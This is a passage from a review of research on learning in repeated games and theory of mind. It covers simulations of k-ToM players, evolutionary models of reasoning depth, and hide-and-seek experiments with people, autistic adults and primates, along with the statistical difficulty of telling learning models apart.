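A medium amount is best for Rowena whatever Colin does, so in the only equilibrium both produce a medium amount and earn 13. In a second version of the game, producing a lot earns her 17 or 14 instead of 15 or 9, and Colin's payoffs do not change. Producing a lot is now best for her, and in the only equilibrium he produces little.

Colin's rule does not depend on Rowena's payoffs. If it always leads to equilibrium, it must lead him to produce little whenever she plays as she would in the second version. She can therefore play that way in the first version too, which raises her payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers Colin's from 13 to 7.

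A teacher can use the same trick in almost every two-player game that has an equilibrium without randomisation, and secure at least what she would get by committing to a move first and letting the other player respond. Averaged over all such games, that is strictly more than she would earn by following the learning rule herself. So if an uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in all games, a player would not want to keep using it against an opponent who also uses it. For the same reason, a population of such learners could not keep out teachers. The exceptions are games in which one outcome is best for everybody, and games that each player can solve just by discarding her own inferior options.

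Schipper doubts that a little more information would solve the problem, because his result holds even within narrow classes of games where a player's own payoffs reveal something about the opponent's. Teachers can also exploit patient Bayesian learners of the kind Kalai and Lehrer describe. A firm that copies whichever competitor did best is surprisingly hard to manipulate, but it doesn't necessarily reach equilibrium.

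Theory of mind would give Colin a better defence, though not a complete one. If he knows Rowena's payoffs, he can see that she is giving up profit to teach him. If he holds out at a medium amount, he loses 1 a round for as long as she persists and gains 6 a round once she gives in. She earns 9 a round during the standoff, 4 less than in equilibrium, to gain only 2. She should therefore give way, but only if she believes that he will hold out, so each now has to predict how stubborn the other is.

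### People facing people

People can exploit a learner whose rule stays fixed. Schipper describes one participant in the Cournot experiment mentioned earlier, who faced a program that always gave the best response to the participant's last output. The participant repeated a cycle of four outputs and earned more than any constant output could. The price in this game can't fall below zero, so a firm loses little by greatly overproducing for one round, and the program responds by producing nothing in the next. By the game's payoffs, a cycle of 108, 68, 54 and 41 units earns about 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for the best constant output and 1,296 in equilibrium.

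The program did not try to infer why the participant was cycling, as a person might have. Experiments in which both players are people show something closer to a contest. In Terracol and Vaksmann's game, one player usually gave way and the pair settled on the other's favourite outcome. In Nyarko and Schotter's version of hide-and-seek, nobody could gain by giving way, and the students' stated forecasts never settled. Players would produce this result whether they kept trying to outguess each other or chose more or less at random.

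Cycling would be stronger evidence that players predict each other, because random players don't cycle. It would not be conclusive, since a player who simply likes to move two places on from her own last choice around the circle of numbers looks just like one who reasons two steps ahead. An experimenter would have to check whether she changes how far she moves when her opponent changes how far he moves.

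The impossibility theorems apply only loosely to people who reason two or three steps ahead. They concern the limit of endless play, while experiments last a few dozen rounds. Foster and Young's result also requires players to be more precise than anyone is. And the theorems are compatible with one player predicting another, as most of Buergi and colleagues' participants did against programs that stayed at one level of reasoning.

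In a competitive game, two people who each reason ten steps ahead are as badly placed to predict each other as two who each reason two steps ahead. Devaine and colleagues found this in simulations where both players had the same order of theory of mind. Poor predictions in hide-and-seek are therefore weak evidence that the players lack theory of mind. Players have a better chance of predicting each other in coordination games, where being predictable helps them.

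## When does theory of mind earn more?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does. When the same two people play repeatedly, a player can do well with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat doesn't require any idea of what the other player wants or believes. Players who use fictitious play also reach equilibrium in zero-sum games without any such idea. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ask why people would need a theory of mind if rules this simple are enough.

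A player who reasons one step deeper than an opponent earns a higher payoff only if the opponent has habits to exploit and no simpler method exploits them as well. Researchers have studied when this is true by having different kinds of players compete in simulations and mathematical models.

### Each order against the one below

The most direct contest comes from de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, who matched simulated players of orders one to four against players one order lower. They used four zero-sum games:

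- rock-paper-scissors
- a version with five moves, in which each move beats exactly one other
- rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, also with five moves, in which each move beats two others
- Limited Bidding, in which both players hold tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bid one in each of five rounds, and the higher token wins the round

In all four, either player can break even on average by choosing at random, so a player can come out ahead over many games only if her opponent is predictable.

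A zero-order player in these simulations estimates how likely each of the opponent's moves is, shifts the estimate towards the opponent's latest move by a fraction called the learning speed, and always plays the best response. A first-order player also predicts what a zero-order opponent would do after seeing her moves. She combines this prediction with her zero-order estimate, weighting it by a confidence that starts at zero, rises when the prediction is right and falls when it is wrong. Each higher order adds one more prediction with its own confidence, so a second-order player can go back to playing like a first-order or zero-order one.

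Suppose both players have the maximum learning speed, so a player using zero-order reasoning expects the opponent to repeat their last move. She is a first-order player who has gained confidence in her predictions, he is a zero-order player, and she has just played paper. He plays scissors, but she foresees this and plays rock. He then plays paper to beat her rock, and she plays scissors. She wins every round, but she would win just as often by always playing the move that her own last move defeats, without considering him.

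Simulated contests over all combinations of learning speeds gave these results for the deeper player:

| Contest | Rock-paper-scissors | Five moves, one winner each | Lizard-Spock | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order against zero | Clear win | Clear win | Smaller win | Clear win |
| Second against first | Clear win | Clear win | Reliable win only if she learns fast | Win, by 0.13 less than first against zero |
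| Third against second | Slim win | Slim win | Win against slow learners, poor results against fast ones | Barely any win |
| Fourth against third | Faster learner wins | Faster learner wins | Mostly the faster learner | No advantage |

(The scores in Limited Bidding run from −1 to 1.)

The third-order player gains so little because his second-order opponent keeps changing how she plays. Both players start with zero-order play, so their first-order predictions work and both move up to first-order play. Their second-order predictions then begin to work, and both move up again. Now none of the second-order player's predictions fit, so she loses confidence in all of them and drifts back to zero-order play. When the third-order player shifts to exploit this, she recognises his new behaviour and moves up again. He can model each of these phases, but he always lags behind her changes. The five-move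 game shows that this limit doesn't come from having only three moves to choose from.

Slow learners are also hard to exploit. After many rounds, a slow zero-order player considers all moves almost equally likely, so a tiny error about his beliefs is enough to make an opponent predict the wrong move.

These gains depend on opponents who always choose the best option, however small its advantage. In lizard-Spock, a zero-order player with the maximum learning speed has two equally good replies and picks one at random, which spoils a first-order player's predictions. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that a shallow player could protect herself by choosing options in proportion to their expected payoff. People's choices are noisy too, so the gains against people would probably be smaller.

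The contests also leave open whether theory of mind is the best use of limited cognitive capacity. In further simulations of rock-paper-scissors, players seemed to gain more from remembering more of the opponent's past behaviour than from representing what the opponent thinks. But in Limited Bidding, where players can't reuse tokens, theory of mind brought benefits that a better memory did not.

### Which orders survive?

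An order that beats the one below it may still fail to spread, because its players also meet each other and may have to cooperate. Devaine and colleagues simulated this with k-ToM players of orders 0 to 4. Every pairing played 512 rounds of hide-and-seek and 512 rounds of a battle of the sexes in which both players lose 1 if they mismatch. They then used the average payoffs to simulate how a population would evolve. At each step, an order's share grew if it earned more than the population average and shrank if it earned less.

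In hide-and-seek, the player with the higher order of theory of mind always won, but by less when the gap between the orders was larger. A 1-ToM player considers only 0-ToM opponents, while a 4-ToM player considers four kinds of opponent and so takes longer to recognize a 0-ToM player. In a population that only competed, order 0 died out first, then order 1, and so on until only order 4 remained. Order 4 won partly because the simulation included no higher order.

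In the battle of the sexes, two 0-ToM players failed to coordinate, and so did two 1-ToM players. Pairs of different orders did much better, and orders above 2 had no advantage over order 2. Players of order 1 earned the most when their partners were of a higher order. 1-ToM players therefore do well when they are rare but badly when they often meet each other. The population settled at about one third 1-ToM and two thirds 2-ToM players.

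Real life mixes competition and cooperation, so Devaine and colleagues varied the share of each and the length of the games. Orders 1 and 2 made up most of the population when the share of cooperation was above a threshold, which was lower in longer games. Order 0 survived only in single-round games. The researchers also added reinforcement learners and players who always played the equilibrium mixture. The reinforcement learners survived only in games of up to about eight rounds, and the equilibrium players never survived.

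This result is appealing because it explains limited reasoning without assuming that thinking takes effort. Devaine and colleagues compare it with estimates from one-shot games, but the levels in those estimates don't match the orders in k-ToM. A better comparison is with Buergi and colleagues' participants, most of whom had a maximum level of 3, which corresponds roughly to 2-ToM.

The threshold means little outside the simulation because it depends on the size of the payoffs. Doubling the stakes in hide-and-seek would change it. The simulation also uses only one game, the battle of the sexes, to represent cooperation. In that game one player has to give way, and a difference in depth of reasoning helps to settle who. Players who could settle it another way, such as by taking turns, might not need a mixture of orders.

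### When new games keep arriving

All of these players repeatedly play the same game, the setting that most favors simple learners. Dale Stahl showed in 1993 that in a fixed game, players who happen to make the right choice do as well as those who reason their way to it, and better if reasoning itself reduces payoffs. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) argue in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* that the advantage of theory of mind appears when games are new.

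In the simplest case of their model, player 1 moves left or right, and player 2 then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Each player knows her own payoff from every outcome but not the other player's. The four outcomes in each round come at random from a pool that gains new outcomes over time.

A naive player 1 does the same thing in every new game, unless one option is better for her whatever player 2 does. She learns only when a game comes back. A player 1 with theory of mind knows that player 2 has preferences, so when she sees him choose a holiday over a bicycle, she expects him to do so again in any game that offers him that choice.

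The model's key parameter is α, which sets how slowly novelty arrives. The nth outcome joins the pool at about round n^α, so a higher α means longer gaps. With α = 3, the numbers grow like this:

| Round | Outcomes in the pool | Pairs of outcomes | Possible games | Rounds so far per pair | Largest share of games already seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 10,000 | 22 | 10% |
| 1 million | 100 | 4,950 | 100 million | 202 | 1% |
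| 1 billion | 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 trillion | 2,002 | 0.1% |

The naive player keeps falling further behind, while the player with theory of mind gets more and more rounds to learn each pair. In general, if the game has T possible endings, the number of games grows like n^T and the number of pairs like n². After t rounds, the share of games seen is at most about t^(1 − T/α), which shrinks to zero when α is below T. Learning the pairs becomes impossible only when α is below 2.

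Kimbrough and colleagues prove that when α is above 2, players with theory of mind eventually learn almost all of the others' preferences. When α is between 2 and T, the type that uses those preferences to reason backwards from the last move takes over the population. When α is below 2, there is too much novelty for any type to keep up. When α is above T, the naive players can keep up too, and the result depends on how well they play the games they know.

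In longer games, theory of mind earns more over a wider range of α. A game with three movers and two options each has eight endings, so the naive player needs α above 8, while the limit for a player with theory of mind stays at 2. That limit doesn't rise because all players see all choices. When the last mover reveals a preference, the earlier movers all learn it at once, and each knows that the others have learned it. A player in a longer game has to learn more people's preferences, but she doesn't have to work out separately who knows what.

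Theory of mind also keeps its advantage if having it carries a small fixed cost. The naive player keeps making mistakes in new games, so the cost only has to be smaller than her losses from those mistakes. A cost for memory would favour theory of mind, since storing 45 preferences takes less memory than storing 10,000 games.

The result depends heavily on what the naive player is allowed to do. Kimbrough and colleagues concede that a naive player who happened to hold the right answer for every possible game would be unbeatable, but they exclude her as implausible. A naive player who learns about parts of games is harder to exclude. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in an earlier paper also called *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, admit that she would do as well as a sophisticated player in two-stage games. She would remember that the holiday followed whenever the holiday and the bicycle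 were on offer, without thinking that player 2 wanted it. She falls behind only in games with three or more stages.

### Ninety rounds with hidden payoffs

Kimbrough and colleagues tested the two-stage game on 174 students, half of them in each role. Each outcome was one of seven fixed payoff pairs, which allowed 21 pairs of outcomes and 105 different games. Students saw only their own payoffs, played with a randomly chosen partner in each of 90 rounds, and learned after each round what everyone in the session had chosen.

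The researchers made the task harder in two steps. From round 16, they dropped games in which one side was better for player 1 whatever player 2 did. From round 31, they also dropped games in which player 1 could find the right side by picking the one with the higher average payoff for herself. Success fell at that point and then rose slowly through the last 60 rounds.

Each additional choice Player 1 had seen between the outcomes now on offer multiplied her odds of choosing correctly by about 1.08. Controlling for these observations removed the general improvement over time. Having played the same game before had no detectable effect, but games seldom repeated, so the estimate is imprecise and the data can't exclude an effect as large as that of the observations.

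The experiment is therefore good evidence that people carry what they learn from one game to another. It is weaker evidence that they do so by attributing preferences, because in a two-stage game the naive player who remembers pairs does equally well.

Kimbrough and colleagues also found that students who reported more autistic traits on two standard questionnaires learned more slowly. The correlations were modest (−0.28 and −0.22) and leave most of the variation between students unexplained. Traits concerning social skills and aloofness mattered most, while attention to detail made no difference.

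### What a defector will do in the next game

Qi and Vul criticize a 2016 version of the model by Robalino and Robson because a player who remembers pairs of outcomes can't use those memories when an outcome is completely new. In Qi and Vul's own simulations, each player can see the other's payoffs and has to infer how much the other cares about that player.

Each player values an outcome as her own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by a weight, which is 1 for a generous player, 0 for a selfish one and −1 for a spiteful one. Players without theory of mind assume the opponent chooses at random and pick the option with the highest expected value. Players with theory of mind assume the opponent has no theory of mind and use Bayes' rule to infer his weight from his choices.

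Suppose the opponent defects in the prisoner's dilemma described above. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random also defects if his weight is below 0.43. The next game is chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each earns 3, and if neither does, both earn nothing. If only one swerves, he earns 2 and the other earns 6. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random drives on if his weight is below 0.14.

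If she initially considered all weights from −2 to 2 equally likely, then after seeing him defect she expects him to drive on with probability 0.88, ignoring noise. She values swerving at 2.1 and driving on at 0.7, so she swerves. A selfish player without theory of mind values driving on at 3 and swerving at 2.5, so she drives on and probably crashes. Tit-for-tat does no better, because it copies the opponent's last option whether or not that option means the same thing in the new game.

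Qi and Vul matched seven types of player with one another for 100 rounds and let the population evolve from equal shares. The outcome depended on how much the games varied:

- When every game was a prisoner's dilemma with varying payoffs, tit-for-tat took over the population.
- When the games could be any that look the same to both players, tit-for-tat soon declined, and the population settled at about 70 per cent selfish players without theory of mind and 30 per cent selfish players with it.
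- When the games could be any with two players and two options, tit-for-tat earned no more than random choice, and selfish players with theory of mind took over.

Players with theory of mind did worse in the second setting because they misjudge each other. Each wrongly assumes that the other expects random choices.

Theory of mind earned more here by improving predictions, not by creating cooperation. Tit-for-tat did best where cooperation mattered most, and the selfish players who won elsewhere defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The simulation left out an obvious rival, a player who returns kindness and judges it by payoffs instead of by which option the other player chose. Such a player might do well in both settings. Qi and Vul also note that a thorough analysis would need to try other starting shares.

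### Wrong beliefs that pay

Evolution doesn't always reward accurate prediction. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot or leave it. In the four-step version, the player who takes the pot earns 0.40, 0.80, 1.60 or 3.20, depending on the step, and the other player earns a quarter of that. If nobody takes it, player 1 earns 6.40 and player 2 earns 1.60.

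At the last step, player 2 prefers 3.20 to 1.60, so by the same backward reasoning as in the trust games, player 1 should take 0.40 at once. In experiments, most games end between one third and two thirds of the way through.

A strategy in this model consists of a belief about the step at which the other player will take the pot and a number of rounds of reasoning. A player who doesn't reason takes the pot at that step, and each round of reasoning moves her choice one step earlier. If she starts from step 3 and reasons twice, she thinks the other will take the pot at step 2 to beat her to it, so she takes it at step 1. At each stage she may make an error that shifts her conclusion by one step in either direction.

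Lenaerts and colleagues let 25 such strategies evolve in a population of 500, in which more successful strategies spread. They chose the error rate (0.19) and the strength of selection to fit the experimental data. Two steps of reasoning became the most common, and more than three were rare. Most players were too optimistic about how long others would wait. A player using one of the most successful strategies assumes that the other player will never take the pot and reasons three steps back from that assumption.

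The result depends on errors. With an error rate below 0.06, the population always ended up taking the pot at once. Above 0.12, selection favoured the optimists. The result also depends on a particular way of reasoning, in which a player moves one step earlier only if that earns her more and otherwise keeps her previous conclusion. Two other versions fitted the data best when players did no reasoning or only one step of it. When the pot stayed the same size, most players didn't reason, and their optimism disappeared.

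The optimism may be a less significant finding than it seems, because selection acts on when players take the pot, not on what they believe. If taking the pot around the middle is profitable, and each round of reasoning leads a player to take it earlier, then a player who reasons has to start from a late step to end up there. A player with no beliefs who waited until the middle would do about as well.

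### What each result depends on

The five studies disagree about how much depth pays, mainly because they set theory of mind against different rivals in different worlds:

| Study | Rivals without theory of mind | What changes | Cost of reasoning | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Weerd and colleagues | Players who track the opponent's moves | Nothing | None | Second order, with little gain beyond it |
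| Devaine and colleagues | The same, plus reinforcement learners and equilibrium players | The mix of two games | None | First and second order together, or the highest order if competition dominates |
| Kimbrough and colleagues | Players who start afresh in every new game | New outcomes arrive | Small fixed cost allowed | Inferring preferences, at moderate rates of novelty |
| Qi and Vul | Tit-for-tat and players who expect random choices | Payoffs in every round | None | First order (the highest in the simulation), when games vary most |
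| Lenaerts and colleagues | Players who take the pot at a fixed step | Nothing | None, or a cost per step | About two steps, with errors |

A cost for higher-order reasoning would change some of these results more than others. In the contests of de Weerd and colleagues, almost any cost would cancel the gain from third-order theory of mind. In Devaine and colleagues' purely competitive population, a cost that rose with each order could keep players from reaching order 4. Their cooperative result might change too, because a 0-ToM player coordinates well with a 1-ToM partner and would have a lower cost than a 2-ToM player. Lenaerts and colleagues added a cost per step of reasoning, and the pattern of beliefs changed only when the cost was excessive.

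The case for theory of mind is strongest when games vary, but it depends on people's preferences changing less than the games do. In both models with changing games, the other player's preferences stay the same, so whatever a player with theory of mind learns about them remains true. If those preferences changed as fast as the games, she would have nothing to carry over from one game to the next.

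Kimbrough and colleagues match players at random in large populations, so players have no reason to hide their preferences from a partner they will probably never meet again. In a long relationship, a player who knew that his partner was studying his choices could fake a preference, as the trustee does when he repays generously at first to keep more later.

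## Who uses theory of mind in these games, and when?

People who are capable of theory of mind may not always use it. For example, someone choosing between slot machines has no reason to think about an opponent's beliefs. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine and colleagues used this fact to measure how much theory of mind adds to a player's score. They had the same people play against the same artificial opponents in a task described both as hide-and-seek against other players and as a casino game.

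### A wall, a tree and two slot machines

The researchers recruited 29 people, with an average age of 22, and excluded three who had done very badly on a memory test. Each person played four games of hide-and-seek and four slot-machine games, each 60 rounds long. In each round of hide-and-seek, the player had 1.3 seconds to look behind a wall or a tree. In the slot-machine game, she had the same time to choose the left or right machine, knowing that exactly one would pay. She then saw whether she had won and which option was correct.

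Four programs picked the winning option in both versions. One followed a random sequence that favoured one side 65 per cent of the time. The other three were k-ToM players of orders 0, 1 and 2, which learned from the participant's choices and tried to pick the option she would not choose.

The laboratory prohibited lying to participants, so the researchers never claimed that the hiders were in the room. They announced that everyone would play against "four different players", explained the roles of hider and seeker, and then told each person privately on screen that she was a seeker. Several people played in the same room at once, so each could assume that the others were hiding. Nobody expressed suspicion afterwards.

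Because the programs, time limits and feedback were the same in both versions, a difference in scores should come from what players believed about their opponent. On average, they did as follows:

| Program | Hide-and-seek | Slot machines |
|---|---|---|
| Biased random sequence | Won | Won |
| 0-ToM | Won | Broke even |
| 1-ToM | Won | Lost |
| 2-ToM | Broke even | Lost |

Averaged over the four programs, players won 1.79 more rounds than they lost in a game of hide-and-seek, and lost 1.28 more than they won in a casino session. They chose correctly in 30.9 of 60 rounds in hide-and-seek and 29.4 in the casino. The gap is only a round and a half, but chance would rarely produce one as large (p = 0.002). The casino loss is less certain, because its p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

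### How to lose to a slot machine

A player who keeps losing must have habits that the program can exploit. For example, she may stay with a machine that has just paid and switch after a miss. Exactly one of the two machines pays in each round, so she always chooses the one that paid last. Once a 1-ToM program has learned that her memory is short, it predicts this choice and puts the prize in the other machine. The prize then alternates between left and right, and she loses every round, although anyone who noticed the alternation would win every round.

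People behaved somewhat like this in the casino, tending to choose the machine that had just paid and to repeat their own last choice. In hide-and-seek, they copied the hider less and alternated more, as simulated 1-ToM and 2-ToM players do.

Devaine and colleagues fitted fourteen models to the choices. Models with theory of mind almost certainly described more people than models without it in hide-and-seek, while models without it described more people in the casino, with probability 0.96. In hide-and-seek, the k-ToM models also beat influence learning, and 2-ToM was about twice as common as 1-ToM. The most common rule in the casino was to stay after a win and shift after a loss, though the fitting procedure does not always distinguish this rule from learning short sequences.

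Losing to a mentalizing program shows that a player was predictable, but not that she lacks theory of mind. The people who lost in the casino game did better in hide-and-seek. Even a player who uses theory of mind can lose to an opponent that uses a higher order of it, as in the simulations by Devaine and colleagues.

### A mind, or anything that reacts?

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of what people believe about their opponent. Everyone played hide-and-seek first and the slot machines later, after two other tests, so tiredness could have lowered the slot-machine scores. People may also try harder when they think they are playing a person. Devaine and colleagues reply that scores against the random sequence were about the same under both descriptions. But this answers the objections only if the description affected scores more against the learning programs than against the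 random one, and their test found no reliable difference of that kind (p = 0.35).

A seeker learns from her instructions that she faces a mind, and also that the hider wants to avoid her and can respond to what she does. Nobody tells the casino player that the machines respond to anything. In the debriefing, some participants said that the hiders responded to their choices, while the slot machines followed complex but predetermined sequences. Anyone who believes the sequence is fixed in advance has no reason to consider how her own choices affect it. Devaine and colleagues concede that people might have done better in the casino if they had been warned about a hidden rule.

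Other experiments have tried to separate the belief that an opponent is human from the belief that it reacts. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020), 24 students played rock-paper-scissors in a scanner against a program that always moved at random. The experimenters described it variously as a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent program that analysed the student's strategy, or a computer following a script. None of the students doubted these descriptions afterwards. The brain regions associated with theory of mind, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides, were more active when students thought the opponent was choosing freely, whether they believed it was a person or a computer. Believing that it was human made a difference in only two of these regions. The descriptions did not affect how often students won,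 but no strategy can beat a random opponent more often than chance.

Konovalov, Hill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Dissecting functional contributions of the social brain to strategic behavior* (2021), using a game that separated the effect of facing a human from the effect of facing a reactive opponent. Most of the brain regions they studied responded to reactive opponents in general, not just human ones. In Ogawa and Kameda's study, participants chose similarly against a person and a learning computer, but their right temporoparietal junction was more active after rounds against a person than after rounds against either kind of computer.

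These results suggest that people start to reason about an opponent when they think it is reacting to them, whether or not they think it is human. The obvious test would be a slot machine that players know is programmed to outguess them, but Devaine and colleagues did not include one.

### Autistic and non-autistic adults

Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, repeated the experiment in Montreal with 24 autistic adults and 24 controls of similar age and IQ. Each group included 21 men, and none of the autistic participants had an intellectual or language disability. Everyone played 16 games of 60 rounds, facing each of the four programs twice under each description. The order of the games was mixed, so tiredness should have affected play under both descriptions about equally.

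The controls again did better in hide-and-seek than at the slot machines, but only against the 1-ToM and 2-ToM programs, which beat them at the slot machines but not in hide-and-seek. This time, the effect of the game's description did depend on the program (p = 0.011), which supports the original study on a point where its own evidence was weak.

The description made no detectable difference to the autistic participants. They lost to the 1-ToM and 2-ToM programs under both descriptions, and did worse than the controls against these programs only when the game was described as hide-and-seek. They beat 0-ToM under both descriptions, while the controls only broke even.

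In the debriefing, both groups seemed to find the descriptions equally credible. The autistic participants succeeded against 0-ToM, so they were probably trying. Raising the maximum earnings per game from one cent to ten dollars also made no difference to either group. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues conclude that autistic adults are unable, rather than unwilling, to use what they know about an opponent's aims.

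The fitted models suggest a more specific explanation. Influence learning best described most of the autistic participants under both descriptions of the game, while the controls varied much more. In simulations, an influence learner beats 0-ToM but loses to 1-ToM and above, and the autistic participants showed the same pattern. An influence learner allows for the effect of her own moves on her opponent. If the model is right, the autistic participants did this even with the slot machines, which did in fact react to their moves.

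Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues computed two scores from the model fits. One, "sophistication", is the average k-ToM order, weighted by how probable each order is given the player's choices. It was lower in the autistic group (p = 0.03, one-sided). But influence learning adds nothing to this score, so an influence learner counts the same as a player with no theory of mind. The group difference did not depend reliably on how the game was described (p = 0.42).

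The "flexibility" score is the probability that a player used different rules in two games:

flexibility = 1 − sum over m of P₁(m) · P₂(m)

where P₁(m) and P₂(m) are the probabilities that rule m produced her choices in the first and second game. The autistic participants scored clearly lower (p = 0.001). However, the score also rises when the models can't tell which rule someone is using. If one rule has a probability of 0.8 in both games, and the other seven share the rest, the score is already about 0.35. If all eight rules are equally likely in both games, it is 0.875. Controls may therefore look flexible partly because their choices are harder to classify.

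A classifier that used only the game results assigned 35 of the 48 people (73 per cent) to the correct group, and adding the two scores raised this slightly, to 38 (79 per cent). The scores also explained 62 per cent of the variation in social symptoms, but this analysis used four predictors and only 20 autistic participants. The standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the figure to about 52 per cent, and the researchers did not test the prediction on new patients.

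### Food in a keeper's hand

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, adapted hide-and-seek for about 40 animals in France and Italy, with four to nine each of chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, rhesus macaques, lion-tailed macaques, mangabeys and ring-tailed lemurs.

A familiar keeper hid a piece of food in one hand and a stone in the other, then held out both fists. The animal touched or pointed at one hand and got the food if that hand held it. Otherwise, the keeper pretended to eat the food, with exaggerated chewing and sounds of pleasure. The keeper hid the food in the hand chosen by a program, and a colleague entered each of the animal's choices into a laptop. Training continued until the animal reliably chose the hand in which it had seen the food. It then had twelve daily sessions of up to 60 rounds, divided between the biased random sequence, 0-ToM and 1-ToM,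 with a different keeper for each program.

Most animals beat the random sequence, so they understood the basic task. They lost to both learning programs, and the species with larger brains did worse overall. Devaine and colleagues think the apes lost because they misread the keeper's intentions. An ape that expects a keeper to feed it has reason to choose the same hand again, because a helpful keeper would put the food there. Both programs can learn to exploit this habit.

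To test this idea, the researchers fitted ten models to the choices of 35 animals. Six of the models included theory of mind. These were the cooperative and competitive versions of influence learning, 1-ToM and 2-ToM. The average probability that an animal used one of these six ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees. Among the apes, the most common model was cooperative influence learning (an estimated 50 per cent). Among the monkeys and lemurs, the most common were reinforcement learning (33 per cent) and win-stay/lose-shift (28 per cent). No species showed strong evidence of 1-ToM or 2-ToM reasoning, which had accounted for 26 and 59 per cent of the people in the 2014 experiment.

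The evidence for theory of mind in apes is weaker than these shares suggest. A cooperative influence learner tends to repeat its own choices, and none of the four simpler models includes a habit of repetition. An ape with that habit could therefore be mistaken for one that expects its keeper to cooperate. However, the animals repeated their choices less against 0-ToM than against the other two programs, which a fixed habit would not explain.

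The comparison with humans is also uneven. The researchers told the people playing hide-and-seek what a hider wants, while the animals had to work out that someone who fed them every day was now trying to outwit them. People in the casino, who also had to work out the rules, mostly seemed to use win-stay/lose-shift, one of the two most common strategies among monkeys and lemurs. A monkey that uses this strategy may lack theory of mind, or it may just not see the game as a contest.

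Across the seven species that Devaine and colleagues studied, the probability of using a theory-of-mind model correlated with brain volume (0.75) but not with social group size (−0.22). With seven species, a correlation of 0.75 has a two-sided p-value of just over 0.05, and a test of whether brain volume was a better predictor than group size gave p = 0.07. The three species with the largest brains are the three apes, so any other difference between apes and the other species could produce the same pattern.

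The species differences are much clearer in the fitted models than in the scores. *Playing hide and seek with primates* (San‑Galli, Devaine and colleagues, 2014) reported preliminary scores for six of the species and found no significant differences between them. Individuals varied more than species did, and at least one member of every species showed mild theory of mind.

### From five to ninety

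The largest set of hide-and-seek data comes from an app. Klindt, Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Does the way we read others' mind change over the lifespan*, analysed results from about 30,000 people who played its games. Executive functions, such as working memory and the ability to hold back a response, matured at around age 20. Simple theory-of-mind skills matured earlier, and more complex ones later. Among adults, people with better executive functions also had better complex theory-of-mind skills.

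The Institut du Cerveau, the Paris research institute that developed the app, reports that the players were aged 5 to 90. After age 40, scores on theory-of-mind tests fell more slowly than scores on executive functions. But the theory-of-mind scores are averages over two tests, and the institute gives no separate results for hide-and-seek.

Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues report that executive functions explained very little of the variation in app players' hide-and-seek performance. This agrees with the 2014 experiment, in which none of the seven side tests, including working memory and empathy, predicted people's earnings. The app results can't show how the use of theory of mind in the game changes with age, because they come from people of different generations and include no casino version for comparison. An older player who loses at hide-and-seek may be reasoning less about the hider, or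 may just be slower to respond.

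## Can choices tell theory of mind from pattern learning?

Devaine and colleagues estimated that 59 per cent of the people in their hide-and-seek experiment used 2-ToM. They fitted fourteen models to each person's sequence of left and right choices and compared which explained it best. To conclude that these people thought about what the hider thought of them, we also have to assume that the fitting method can distinguish the models using a few hundred choices, and that the fourteen models include the simpler rules people might be using instead. Even then, a model with a variable called a belief can fit the choices of a player who computes nothing like it.

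Choices alone cannot always close that last gap. Consider a rock-paper-scissors player who repeats her move after a win, plays the move that beats her own after a tie, and plays the move that neither player chose after a loss. She looks only at her results. But in every case her next move beats her opponent's last one, so she makes the same choices as a player who expects the opponent to repeat his last move. Brockbank and Vul (2021) warn in *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* that a rule about outcomes and a rule about the opponent can be equivalent.

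### Data with a known origin

Most pairs of models are not exactly equivalent, so in principle enough data would separate them. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested whether the methods economists were using could do this in practice. He simulated players who followed a known learning rule and applied four statistical approaches to their choices. All four had difficulty identifying the rule.

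Two models are hard to tell apart when both predict nearly random choices. Suppose the true model gives one option a probability of 0.55 in every round, and a rival model gives both options 0.50. Each choice then favours the true model by only 0.005 in log-likelihood on average, so it takes about 600 choices to reach a likelihood ratio of twenty to one. If the true model's probability were 0.70, about 36 choices would be enough. People in games with mixed equilibria try to be unpredictable, so their choices are closer to the first case. In Hampton's inspection game, the log-likelihood per choice was 0.011 higher for influence learning than for fictitious play. At that rate, a single player would have to make about 270 choices to reach twenty to one, but Hampton's fits used 100 rounds per player.

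James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, examined whether the trouble comes from EWA itself. They simulated EWA players in two bidding tasks and compared the players' bidding probabilities after 50 rounds. In one task, a buyer names a bid, a random draw sets the price, and she buys if the price is below her bid. In this task, a reinforcement learner (δ = 0, φ = 1) was statistically indistinguishable from a player who counts forgone payoffs in full (δ = φ = 1) at every value of the growth parameter g from 0.2 upwards. James and Reagle then kept the parameters fixed and redrew the random prices 999 times. For most settings in this task, practically every rerun gave a statistically significant difference even though the learning rule was the same. The test was therefore a poor guide to whether two players in this task used the same rule. The parameters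 had a more detectable effect on behaviour in the other task, an auction in which the highest bidder pays her own bid. The test compares only the final probabilities, so a method that uses the whole sequence of choices might do better.

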